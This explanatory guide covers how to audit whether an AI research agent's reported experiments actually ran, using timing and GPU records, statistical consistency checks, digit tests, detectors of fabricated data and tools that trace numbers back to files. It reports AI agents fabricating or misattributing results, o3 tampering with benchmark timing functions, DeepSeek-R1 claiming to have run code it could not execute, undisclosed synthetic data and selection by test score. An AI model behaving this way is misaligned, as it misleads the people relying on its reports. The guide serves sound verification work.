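Very even times are worth checking, because the first training step often takes longer than the rest while the software sets itself up, and the run may pause each time it saves the model. Ten runs of exactly 4 minutes each would be odd. However, some programs print progress at fixed intervals or round times to the nearest minute. A genuine log can also be evenly spaced if it records a simulated component, as with the progress messages that `evaluate.py` prints almost exactly 5 seconds apart.

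Irregular times are weak evidence of a real run, since a model can easily write uneven intervals. Consistent numbers in a log are not much better evidence. Suppose the log in the example lists 2,000 steps of 100,000 tokens, each taking 0.12 seconds. The steps add up to the reported 200 million tokens and 4 minutes, but a model can get the 0.12 by dividing 240 seconds by 2,000 steps when it writes the log. The H100 would still have had to work at five times its maximum speed.

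An agent may also be able to change the code that measures durations inside a run. The Decoder reports that METR caught o3 doing this in a timed benchmark, where it replaced Python's standard timing functions with code that returned artificially short durations. A recipient checking a claim about speed therefore needs times measured outside the agent's program.

### Scheduler, GPU and billing records

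Other systems often keep separate records of running times. A cluster's scheduler records when each job started and ended and which machine it used. Monitoring software may record the activity of the graphics processor (GPU), and a company that rents out machines charges for the time. The ten training runs in the example need at least 200 minutes on an H100, or about 3.3 GPU-hours, whereas ten runs of 4 minutes add up to about 0.67 GPU-hours.

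| Record | What ten runs as described should show | Why a matching record is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler history | At least 20 minutes per run on one H100 | The job may have waited or run another script |
| GPU monitoring | Heavy memory use and sustained high power draw | Another program may have used the processor |
| Rental bill | At least 3.3 H100-hours | An idle machine usually costs the same as a busy one |

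GPU monitoring is the most informative of the three about what the machine was doing. Training a model with 1 billion parameters in the usual way takes about 16 gigabytes of memory for the parameters and the numbers used to adjust them, before counting the data. If memory use never rose above 2 gigabytes, the machine did not train the model in that way. The "GPU utilisation" percentage is less helpful. On Nvidia processors it measures how much of the time any program was running on the GPU, so a trivial calculation in a loop can bring it close to 100%.

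The recipient should match these records to the claimed runs by job number, machine and start time. A monthly bill for 500 GPU-hours could include the ten runs, but it could also be entirely for other work. Some legitimate runs have no bill because the researcher owns the machine or has free credit.

### Why dates and times can be wrong

A file's modification date shows when its contents last changed, according to the computer that stored it. Copying, downloading or unpacking the file can replace that date with the current one. Git does not keep modification dates, so all the files in a freshly downloaded repository may appear to date from the same minute. A results file that seems newer than the report may just have been downloaded later.

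Logs can disagree because one machine records local time and another uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The difference is often a whole number of hours, and a change to summer time can add or remove an hour. The clock on a rented machine may also be wrong until it synchronises with a time server. A constant offset across all entries suggests a clock or time-zone problem. If the offset changes from one line to the next, the recipient should look for another cause.

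A wrong date in a report may be a model's mistake about today's date, like the wrong year in one of the Agents4Science audits. Such a date did not come from a correctly set clock, but the work may still have taken place.

Anyone who controls a file, including an agent with command-line access, can also change its dates on purpose with a single command, and Git accepts whatever commit date the user supplies. When the order of events matters, the time a hosting service received the commit is better evidence than the commit's own date. Signed timestamps from an independent service are better still, but someone has to request them when the work is done.

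## Testing whether the statistics are possible and the data plausible

The numbers in a results package can be inconsistent with each other or with the procedure that was supposed to produce them. The recipient can start checking for this with only the report and a calculator. If the package includes raw data, they can also test whether the values vary the way real measurements do.

### Means that no set of scores can give

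Each answer on the test in the example is either right or wrong, so the number of right answers is a whole number. Five seeds of recipe A on 150 items give 750 answers. If 637 are right, the mean accuracy is 0.8493, which rounds to 0.849. If 638 are right, it is 0.8507, which rounds to 0.851. No whole number of right answers gives the reported mean accuracy of 0.850.

Brown and Heathers named this check GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means. A mean m reported to d decimal places could have been up to h = 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ higher or lower before rounding. With N outcomes, the mean is possible only if a whole number lies between these two values:

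N × (m − h) and N × (m + h)

For recipe A, the two values are 637.125 and 637.875, so no whole number of right answers would fit. For recipe B, with its mean of 0.813, they are 609.375 and 610.125, so 610 right answers would fit.

Recipe B's pass is weak evidence in its favour. The gap between the two values is 0.75, so about three in four invented means would pass by chance. With 1,000 outcomes or more, every mean given to three decimal places passes. A single seed's accuracy is a much stricter test, because only about 15% of three-decimal values are possible on 150 items. The ten separate accuracies are therefore worth requesting.

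If the results file stores those accuracies at full precision, each one multiplied by 150 should be a whole number, apart from a tiny rounding error. The simulated `evaluate.py` draws each accuracy from a bell curve, so nearly all its values would fail this test. For example, an accuracy of 0.8431795 would mean 126.48 right answers. A script that drew "right" or "wrong" at random for every item would pass.

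GRIM assumes that every seed has the same number of items and that every answer counts equally. If the grader discarded one unreadable answer from a seed, that seed has 149 outcomes and the mean need not be a multiple of 1/750. The same is true if the grader gave partial credit or the average is weighted by topic.

Early rounding can also produce an impossible mean. Suppose the script saved each accuracy to two decimal places, as 0.83, 0.85, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.86. Their mean is exactly 0.850 and their standard deviation is 0.012, as reported. But the underlying scores could be 125, 127, 128, 129 and 129 out of 150, which give a true mean of 0.851. The results file would show whether the script rounded the accuracies before averaging them.

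A related method, SPRITE, reconstructs datasets that could have produced a reported summary. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a review from July 2026, lists it beside GRIM. For recipe B, the scores 119, 121, 122, 123 and 125 give the reported mean and standard deviation. This shows that the summary is possible, but not that anyone obtained those scores.

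### Recomputing the significance test

The t statistic follows from the means, the standard deviations and the number of seeds. With n seeds for each recipe, the formula is:

t = (mean A − mean B) ÷ √((SD A² + SD B²) ÷ n)

The reported values give t = 0.037 ÷ 0.00859, or about 4.31. Allowing for rounding in all four inputs, t could be anywhere from 4.04 to 4.59, but the report gives 2.91.

The p-value follows from t and the degrees of freedom. With 8 degrees of freedom, a t of 2.91 gives a p-value of about 0.020, or 0.010 if the test counts differences in one direction only. The report gives 0.003. Two lines of Python reproduce both checks:

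```python
from scipy.stats import t, ttest_ind_from_stats
print(2 * t.sf(2.91, 8))                                       # 0.0196
print(ttest_ind_from_stats(0.850, 0.012, 5, 0.813, 0.015, 5))  # t = 4.31, p = 0.0026
```

The reported p-value agrees with the means and standard deviations, but the reported t does not. The sender may have copied t from another comparison, or a model may have guessed it. Neither a paired test nor mislabeled standard errors would explain the mismatch. Pairing the runs by seed would leave 4 degrees of freedom, and the reported t of 2.91 would then give p = 0.044. If the reported deviations were really standard errors, t would be 1.93.

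The program statcheck automates the second check by finding test results in a paper's text and recomputing their p-values. *Statistical inconsistency*, a guide to these methods, reports that statcheck's sensitivity and specificity were above 95% for properly formatted results in a validity study. The program relies on the American Psychological Association's reporting style, so it will miss results given only as means and standard deviations in a table.

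People also make these mistakes. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, a study of clinical trials, cites an automated check that found large errors in up to 5% of published p-values and confidence intervals. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask for the calculation, but it does not show that a model invented the result. A match is also weak evidence that the experiment was run, since the accuracies themselves may be simulated.

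### Final digits

The last digit of a finely measured quantity is usually close to random. Suppose a log gives the training error to four decimal places at 200 steps, and the error varies by much more than 0.0001 from one step to the next. Each final digit should then appear about 20 times. An invented log might have these counts:

| Final digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
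| Count | 6 | 14 | 22 | 27 | 21 | 9 | 20 | 34 | 28 | 19 |

A chi-square test measures how far the counts are from equal. For each digit, the recipient squares the difference between the count and 20, divides by 20, and adds up the results. The total here is 33.4. With ten digits, and so 9 degrees of freedom, random digits would give a total this high in about one in 9,000 logs. The test usually requires an expected count of at least five per digit, so at least 50 values.

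Genuine data can fail the test for ordinary reasons. Accuracies on 150 items, rounded to three decimal places, can end only in 0, 3 or 7. Some software also drops final zeros, writing 0.8410 as 0.841.

Benford's law is often the wrong test for experimental results. It predicts that a share log₁₀(1 + 1/d) of the numbers start with the digit d, so 30.1% start with 1 and 4.6% start with 9. It works for quantities that range over several powers of ten, such as town populations. Accuracies close to 0.85 nearly all start with 8, whether they were measured or fabricated.

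### Repeated rows, related variables and spread

Copied data is easy to look for. The recipient can count identical rows, subtract one column from another, and compare a column with itself after moving it down a few places. If the error curves for two recipes differ by exactly 0.02 at every step, one is probably a copy of the other with a constant added. Repetition is weak evidence of copying when only a few values are possible, as in a list of right and wrong answers.

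Related measurements should also vary together. In the example, some of the 150 items will be harder than others, and models trained with the same recipe should tend to miss the same ones. If two models each miss 22 items independently, they will share about 3.2 mistakes (22 × 22 ÷ 150). If every pair shares only about three, the answers look like independent random draws. A script that simulates each answer separately would pass GRIM but produce this pattern.

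Too little variation can also be a sign of fabrication, but the expected amount depends on the experiment. The report states that every model was tested on the same items, so the small standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.015 are no cause for suspicion here. If each seed had been tested on its own random set of 150 items, the choice of items alone would have produced a standard deviation of about √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 150) = 0.029 for recipe A. Chance would then produce two deviations as small as those reported less than once in 100 such experiments.

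Even a good test misses most cases of too little variation. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* tested an automated method on simulated trials, and the method found only 16% of those whose groups were too similar. Differences between groups can't be smaller than zero, so it takes many small differences to show convincingly that the groups are too similar.

### How models choose random numbers

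A model that fabricates measurements has to make up their random variation. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) sent six models a total of 75,600 requests for a random number, in seven languages and at six temperature settings. When the range was 1 to 10, the models strongly preferred 7, which GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose about 80% of the time. When the range was 1 to 5, the models mostly chose 3 and almost never chose 1 or 5.

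One of the six, DeepSeek-R1, showed its reasoning. In more than 60% of the samples it suggested using Python's random-number function, and in many of them it claimed to have run the function, although it could not execute code.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, asking each model for 1,000 numbers per distribution. When a model wrote all 1,000 in one reply, the median model's numbers passed a statistical test for 7% of the distributions, and the best model's for 40%. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models didn't pass for any distribution.

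In their most relevant test for someone examining experimental data, six models wrote descriptions of people whose heights were supposed to have a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The actual standard deviations were between 0.9 and 5.6 cm, so including the correct figure in the instructions was not enough to make the models reproduce that variation.

Long lists can have patterns that a count of digits would miss. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to write 1,024 random digits in one reply. The digit frequencies were sometimes fairly accurate, but in some lists the values repeated every ten places. When the models chose one number at a time with all their earlier choices in context, they tended not to repeat the last one. Comparing a column with a copy of itself shifted by one or more rows can reveal both patterns.

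Invented identifiers may repeat as well. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began the random strings it made up with the same characters, such as "K7mP9xQ2". A recipient who suspects that a model made up a run identifier could ask the same model for several more and compare them.

These biases depend on the task and may differ when a model writes a table of results, so they don't give a detection rate for fabricated experiments. To test whether the uneven digit frequencies in training text carry over to models' answers, *Benford's Curse* (2025) gave six open models problems whose correct answers used all digits equally often. The models' answers used some digits more often than others. Coronado-Blázquez, however, points out that models asked for a random number hardly ever chose 1, which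 they would favour if they simply copied the frequency of numbers in text.

### The eye-surgery dataset

The best-known fabricated dataset from a language model dates from 2023. Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare asked GPT-4 for data on patients with keratoconus, a condition that thins the cornea. They told it to support the false conclusion that transplants replacing the full thickness of the cornea gave worse results than those replacing only its front layers. Medical Technology, a trade magazine, reports that the dataset would have looked perfectly plausible to an untrained eye.

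*Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data. They found that some patients' names did not match their recorded sex and that ages clustered in an unlikely way, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

Wjst's blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* lists seven flaws in the dataset, which Wjst obtained from the Italian team. The flaws included the mismatched names, a large number of patients aged exactly 17 and elective operations at weekends. One measure of eyesight had only five different values, and no values were missing anywhere in the dataset. A chi-square test showed that the second and third digits of two variables were unevenly distributed. Wjst did not use Benford's law because it does not apply to such data.

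Real datasets can have no missing values, so Wjst goes too far in calling this impossible in real life. Medical researchers sometimes publish only the complete records, and an automated evaluation of a language model normally has no missing values. The names and weekend operations are better evidence because they conflict with how the hospital would have worked. Many of the other variables had neat bell curves, so a script may have generated them. A script that raised every age below 17 to 17 would also explain the cluster at that age.

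### Later tests of detectors

Taloni told Medical Technology that a forger who learned of a flaw could fix it with further prompts. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. They had GPT-4o create 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies and applied 304 forensic tests, of which 103 (33.9%) found signs of fabrication, including mismatched names, weekend visits, wrong ages and repetitive final digits. Variables that should have been related often had correlations below 0.1.

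The team then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding these flaws and created 12 more datasets. This time 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) flagged a problem, and four datasets passed as authentic. If every test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15 would have flagged genuine data. Not all the tests work that way, since a mismatch such as a man's name on a woman's record isn't a chance result, but the improved datasets were clearly much harder to tell from real ones. The team examined only synthetic datasets, so its figures do not show how often the same tests would flag genuine records.

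Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, compared 1,012 recent papers by people with 976 papers about language technology that they had GPT-4o write with invented result tables. To score a table, they used another language model to measure how surprising its text was, first with the numbers hidden and then with only the digits visible. Invented tables tended to have conventional headings but unusual digits. The differences between neighbouring values were also less consistent than in real tables.

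A classifier that used these and other features reached an AUROC of 0.987. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUROC fell to 0.883 on papers written by GPT-5.2, which the classifier had not seen in training. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye reached 0.66.

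The study took every genuine table from a paper by people and every invented one from a paper by a model. The classifier may therefore be partly detecting how models format tables, and it could flag an agent's genuine results as suspicious. This is a serious limitation for anyone who receives AI-generated research. A fairer test for them would compare real and invented results from the same agent.

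### Whether generated data leaves traces

Il Foglio's *To rid ourselves of corrupt science, we need even more science* (2026) argues against relying on statistical forensics. When people invent measurements, they avoid repeated values and keep the numbers too close to the mean. They may also copy a block of data and rescale it, or report an impossible average. According to the article, data from a generative model has none of these flaws because the model has learned the patterns of real data, including believable noise, correlations and missing values. Each new detection method also becomes training material for the next forgery. Schneider (2026), in *How AI will end science fraud*, likewise warns that AI tools can now produce perfect raw data, but adds that AI can also be trained to find tiny duplications.

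Models can leave traces when they invent data. In tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues, numbers typed by a model repeated certain values too often or varied too little, much like numbers people invent. A script written by a model can avoid these faults by using a proper random-number generator, but it can introduce others.

*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compared both kinds of fabrication with measurements from a real electrical circuit. Resistance is voltage divided by current, but real instruments measure with some error, so separately measured values of the three never agree exactly. The typical disagreement was about 0.006 ohms in the real data and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in data from the model's scripts. The second figure is no more than the computer's rounding error, so the scripts had evidently calculated one quantity from the others.

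Giving the model the full experimental procedure didn't help. Kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate, and is about 3 for a bell curve. The script's data then had a kurtosis of 65.4, and when the model typed the data directly, it exceeded 200. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot produce valid data for experiments outside their training, but one circuit is too little evidence for such a general claim. Exact agreement between columns is also normal if the laboratory's own software calculated one of them.

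The table shows what a recipient might expect from the two kinds of invented number in the example. Either kind can pass by luck or through careful work.

| Check | Numbers typed by a model | Numbers drawn by a simple script |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM | May fail | Fails if the script draws whole accuracies, passes if it draws each answer |
| Agreement between the means, t and p | May fail | Usually passes, because code calculated them |
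| Final digits | May show favourite digits | Usually passes |
| Repeated sequences | Possible in long lists | Unlikely unless the script reuses a seed |
| Shared mistakes between models | Hard to keep consistent over 1,500 answers | Too few, unless the script gives items different difficulties |

Separate runs may reuse the same seed. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code, the scripts usually set no seed, but separate runs still gave the same numbers, perhaps because the execution environment fixed the seed. The models did better when told to use the current time as the seed, although Gemini 2.5 did not always do so.

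In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through the code of a simple generator without any tools and produced the right digit 94.3% of the time. Working through the code takes a lot of text for each number, so a model is unlikely to fill a long log this way.

Statistical tests can miss the best forgeries. A forger who has real data can reuse its values, which is one of the methods *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* used to fake biological measurements. The paper's detectors were trained on both genuine and fake samples, but someone who receives the results of a new experiment often has no genuine samples for comparison. An agent could also run a smaller experiment and present the results as those of the larger one. These results would pass statistical tests because they are real measurements from the smaller experiment.

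### False alarms and multiple tests

A flag from an imperfect detector can easily be wrong if most packages are genuine. Suppose a detector flags 80% of invented packages and 10% of genuine ones, and one package in ten is invented. Of 1,000 packages, it will flag 80 invented ones and 90 genuine ones.

Running many tests creates further false alarms. If a recipient runs 20 independent tests on genuine data and treats any p-value below 0.05 as suspicious, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. The digit counts above would still fall below this threshold, with a p-value of about 0.0001. The recipient should choose the tests before looking at the data, because almost any dataset has some odd feature that a test designed afterwards could flag.

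Treating related variables as independent exaggerates the evidence against a dataset. In clinical trials, investigators check whether the treatment groups were more alike, or more different, at the start than random assignment would make them. If two groups happen to have similar weights, they will probably have similar waist measurements too, so these should not count as two separate coincidences. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, show that it is extremely difficult to prove such data inconsistent with chance without knowing how the variables are correlated. The same applies to an agent's scores on similar benchmarks.

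Reliable methods are still scarce even in medicine. *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* cites a 2021 editorial in which Cochrane, a publisher of medical evidence reviews, described an urgent need for validated statistical tests. An accusation of fabrication should therefore not depend on an unusual distribution alone.

GRIM needs no correction for multiple tests, because chance cannot produce an impossible mean. If a mean fails the test, either the reported number is wrong or an assumption about rounding, test size or scoring is wrong. For the 0.850 in the example, the sender can resolve this by giving the number of correct answers and the number of items for each of the five seeds.

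## Tracing reported numbers to files, and using models as auditors

If the package includes the agent's result files, the recipient can check where each reported number came from. The obvious method is to search the files for the number. For example, Recipe B's reported mean accuracy is 0.813, and a search might well find 0.813 in a results file.

That match doesn't settle the question, because the same digits can belong to a different quantity. A single seed with 122 right answers out of 150 also scores 0.813, so the agent may have reported one run as the average of five. The match could also be an error rate from a training log or a setting in a configuration file. Some matches are coincidences, because research agents save so many numbers. If the files contain 2,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, an invented number with three decimal places has about an 86% chance of matching at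 least one of them after rounding.

### Where unsupported numbers come from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often such matches mislead. They took 256 numbers from 18 submissions to *Into the Unknown*, the test of open research problems for which nine agents had submitted papers and files. Annotators looked for each number's source in the agent's files and set aside 45 numbers that were settings, such as a tolerance, or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable, meaning that a file gave that value for the quantity the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the files only with a different meaning, and six had no source there.

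Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed. The sample overrepresented numbers that an automated checker had accepted, and after correcting for this, the team estimates that 81% were misattributed. The table gives some of their examples.

| What the paper reported | Where the value occurred in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different test |
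| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline method |
| An error of 0.144 for a control condition | The result of a different condition |
| A 1.57-fold increase in quantum operations | A log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 for one model | A configuration setting |

A plain search for the value misses most errors like these. It accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the study's first sample and 87% in its second. When the team shifted reported values by seven units in the last decimal place, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files.

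One weakness of the labels is that both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, but only after the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five changed, all towards "wrong source", so the count of 47 may be slightly low.

The official judge's comments on all 135 submissions describe similar errors. In one paper the agent claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, and in another it claimed ten seeds when nine had run. Submissions failed 52% of the judge's checks on whether the paper matched the code, but only 1% of its checks for hard-coded values.

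### A checker that compares context

The team also wrote a program, the claim-to-evidence checker, that looks at what a number describes as well as its value. The program uses no language model, so it gives the same verdict every time. It works in five steps:

1. It extracts numbers from the paper, together with the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It skips whole numbers, most of which are counts or years, and anything with only one significant digit.
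2. It lists the numbers in the result files with the words that label them there, such as a column heading or the rest of a log line. It ignores code and notes.
3. It finds every entry in the files that rounds to the reported value, and discards those from large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores how well the words around each matching entry fit the words around the number in the paper.
5. It repeats the search with slightly different values, called decoys, to see whether they score as well.

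An early version also listed the text of the agent's own finished paper, so the paper could be used as evidence for its own claims. Anyone who searches a package by hand can make the same mistake.

In step 3, a reported value v with d decimal places matches a value u in the files if:

|u − v| ≤ 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages the checker also tries 100 × u, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. The score in step 4 depends on how many words the two contexts share:

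score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in the two contexts combined × words in the paper's context)

Suppose the sentence in the paper has nine relevant words and the entry in the file has four. If they share three, they have ten distinct words between them and the score is 3 ÷ √(10 × 9), or about 0.32. If they share only one, the score is 1 ÷ √(12 × 9), or about 0.10. The checker picks the entry with the highest score and accepts it only if that score is at least 0.12.

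A reported value could reach that score by luck if the file contains many similar results, so the checker compares it with the decoys. It creates ten of them by moving the reported value up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place, then scores each one. It certifies the reported value only if it scores higher than every decoy.

Two numbers from the study show how the checker works. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy", a quantity from quantum physics, of 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the files matched, and the better match was 0.87487, labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a model that worked from raw sensor data. That value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker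 did not certify it. The annotators, who could not see these verdicts, labelled the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

### Certified and uncertified numbers

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators judged 78 of those traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 97%). The team fixed the thresholds before anyone labelled a number, so it could not have tuned them to the labels.

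The context score and the decoys guard against different errors. With the score alone, the checker would have certified more numbers with the same precision (95 of 103 traceable), but also 18.9% of the deliberately wrong values. Adding the decoys cut that to 1.3%. The decoys matter most when an agent has made up a number and a similar value happens to have a plausible label.

Because its rules are strict, the checker also certified only about a third of the traceable numbers, after correction for sampling. Of the 126 numbers it did not certify, 80 were traceable, so a reader who took "not certified" to mean "false" would be wrong about most of them.

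The team examined 37 of the traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker had found the right entry but scored it just below the threshold, typically because the sentence listed several results and the extra words lowered the score. In six, neighbouring values in a dense grid of results scored just as well as the right entry. In the other 18, a different entry scored highest, often a log line. These failures depend on how an agent writes its sentences and labels its files, and none is evidence that a number is wrong, so a person has to look at the uncertified numbers.

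Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the best integrity scores from the official judge, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge checks only two or three numbers in each submission. These may have been headline figures that Opus 5.5 had reported correctly, while many of the remaining numbers were hard to trace. The team treats this explanation as a hypothesis, but it is still a good reason to check a few numbers at random as well as the headline result.

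### How far the finding extends

All 53 unsupported numbers come from one benchmark, whose agents started with working code and data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not claim that agents in general misreport more often than they fabricate. *FABSCORE* covered older systems and a conference, and found nearly three times as many simulated, hard-coded and mock values as misreported results.

Tracing also can't detect numbers that were invented before they were saved to a file. The annotators counted a number as traceable if a result file supported it, wherever the file's contents had come from. The simulated `evaluate.py` saves random accuracies to `results.json`, so a number copied correctly from that file would be traceable, and the checker could certify it. An agent can also write a results file directly, without running an experiment. The study therefore shows that agents often report numbers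 their files don't support, but it does not measure how often the files' contents are invented.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tests this blind spot on 74 small packages, each with a planted fault. A package contains a scientific program, a run log, a results file and a short report that cites a source for every number. In 49 packages the fault made the log, results and report disagree, and an automatic comparison of numbers with their sources caught all 49. In the other 25, the same wrong value appeared in all three, and the comparison caught none.

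A language model that also read the code flagged 23 of those 25. In one case it calculated that the answer should be 1, not the reported 1,000. It also flagged 12 of the 74 packages without planted faults, although the investigators decided on a closer reading that eight of those flags were right. These programs were small enough for a model to calculate the answer itself. An auditing model could not calculate the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters, but it could detect that a script sets the accuracy to 0.85.

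### Language models as verifiers and judges

A model can match a description to a file's label even when they share no words, so it should be able to trace numbers that the checker misses. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the context of each number and the three best-matching entries from the files. The model accepted 95% of the traceable numbers. It also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven.

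Of the numbers the model accepted, 89% were traceable, compared with 92% of those the checker certified. The model's rate was this high because it also accepted many good numbers, but it missed more than a third of the bad ones. Combining the two methods works better. On 129 numbers that the team had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. The team suggests certifying what the checker can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

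Models disagree more when they judge a whole submission. GPT-6 Astra was the official judge in *Into the Unknown*, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark 30 of the submissions again with the same instructions, questions and grading code. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed six. Claude passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

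A seven-to-one split would arise by chance about 7% of the time, but the second judge was also more lenient across the individual questions, a difference less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). Each judge gave very consistent marks when it graded the same submission again, so repeating the grading with one model would not have revealed the disagreement. Nobody has established which judge was more accurate.

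GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, and Claude Opus 5.5 both found the fewest faults in OpenAI's agents and the most in the open-weight ones, so a bias in GPT-6 Astra towards OpenAI, its developer, is unlikely to explain that order. Compared with the official judge, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer. It failed them on 8.1% of integrity questions, while the official judge failed them on 16.7%. This could be favouritism, but with 30 submissions the difference between the groups could also be chance, and the two judges worked in different harnesses with different access to the files.

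Agreement can be closer when the question is narrower. *ReproBridge* (2026) used two models, Codex and Claude, to audit agents' attempts to reproduce published results. Two people reviewed 818 outcomes and judged 779 valid. Each model wrongly flagged only four of the valid outcomes, but Codex caught seven more of the 39 invalid ones than Claude did.

### What two research systems left out of their papers

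*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) describes four tests of Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a project from idea to finished paper. The researchers invented a task so that the models behind the systems could not have seen it in training. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", decided whether a sequence of coloured shapes was acceptable. The systems had to develop a method for learning the rule from examples.

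| Question | Test | Agent Laboratory | AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it choose easy datasets? | Choose 4 of 20 datasets without knowing their difficulty | Took the first four on the list in 82.4% of selections | Chose from the easiest group 47.1% of the time if it could see earlier methods' scores, and 18.0% if not |
| Does it learn from the test answers? | Use test data with 20% or 30% of the answers wrong | No, but used a subset or synthetic data in 2 of 20 runs | No, but used a subset or synthetic data in 5 of 20 runs |
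| Does it report only the flattering metric? | Use two equally valid metrics, one of which gives a lower score | Followed the order in the instructions | Often replaced them with its own |
| Does it select experiments by test score? | Choose among five experiments after the investigators reverse their test scores | Chose the one with the worst training and validation scores in 10% of trials, up from 1% | Did so in 49% of trials, up from 0% |

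The wrong answers in the second test limited the score a method could be expected to reach. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would still disagree with the 20% or 30% of test answers that were wrong, so it should score about 80% or 70%. AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four runs. The investigators found that in those runs the system had sampled the data or generated its own instead of using the full dataset, and the finished papers sometimes did not mention this. According to its logs, Agent Laboratory used a synthetic dataset for faster training or prototyping, but its paper did not disclose this either.

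The fourth test checks whether a system selects experiments by their test scores, which no single run can reveal. Researchers are supposed to choose between versions of a method by their scores on validation data, and use the test data once at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments in which the same one was best on every measure, then swapped the test scores so that this experiment had the worst. AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 82.0% of trials before the swap and 31.5% afterwards, so its choice evidently depended on the test scores.

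This kind of selection inflates a result even if every run was real. Suppose an agent tries 20 equally good versions of recipe A and tests each on its own random set of 150 items. If each version's true accuracy is 0.85, the best of the 20 would typically score about 0.90. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a similar case with newer agents from *InnovationEval*, a case study by the research institute Epoch AI. The agents carried out many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, disclosing this only in passing or not at all.

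Shah presented the findings at a research integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026, and the press used stronger terms than the preprint. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, he said the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. Library Learning Space (2026), which reposted the start of *Science*'s report, lists "making up data" among the violations. The preprint describes undisclosed synthetic datasets and a biased selection step, and reports no evidence of deliberate misuse of metrics. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" but pointed out that such tools already carry warnings that they need human oversight.

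Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect these four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a yes-or-no judgment on whether the fault was present.

| | Paper only (%) | Paper, logs and code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4 | 74.0 |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0 | 78.3 |
| Sound projects flagged | 44.3 | 30.0 |

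With only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, but it still flagged three in ten sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. The investigators planted some of the faults by hand and altered the logs to match, so the model's accuracy on naturally occurring faults may differ.

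### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

*BadScientist* tested how reviewers judge fabricated research when they see only the paper. GPT-5 invented data, drew figures from it and wrote papers without running any experiments. Three models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored the papers. *BadScientist* set the acceptance threshold by having the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and matching the conference's actual acceptance rate of about 32%.

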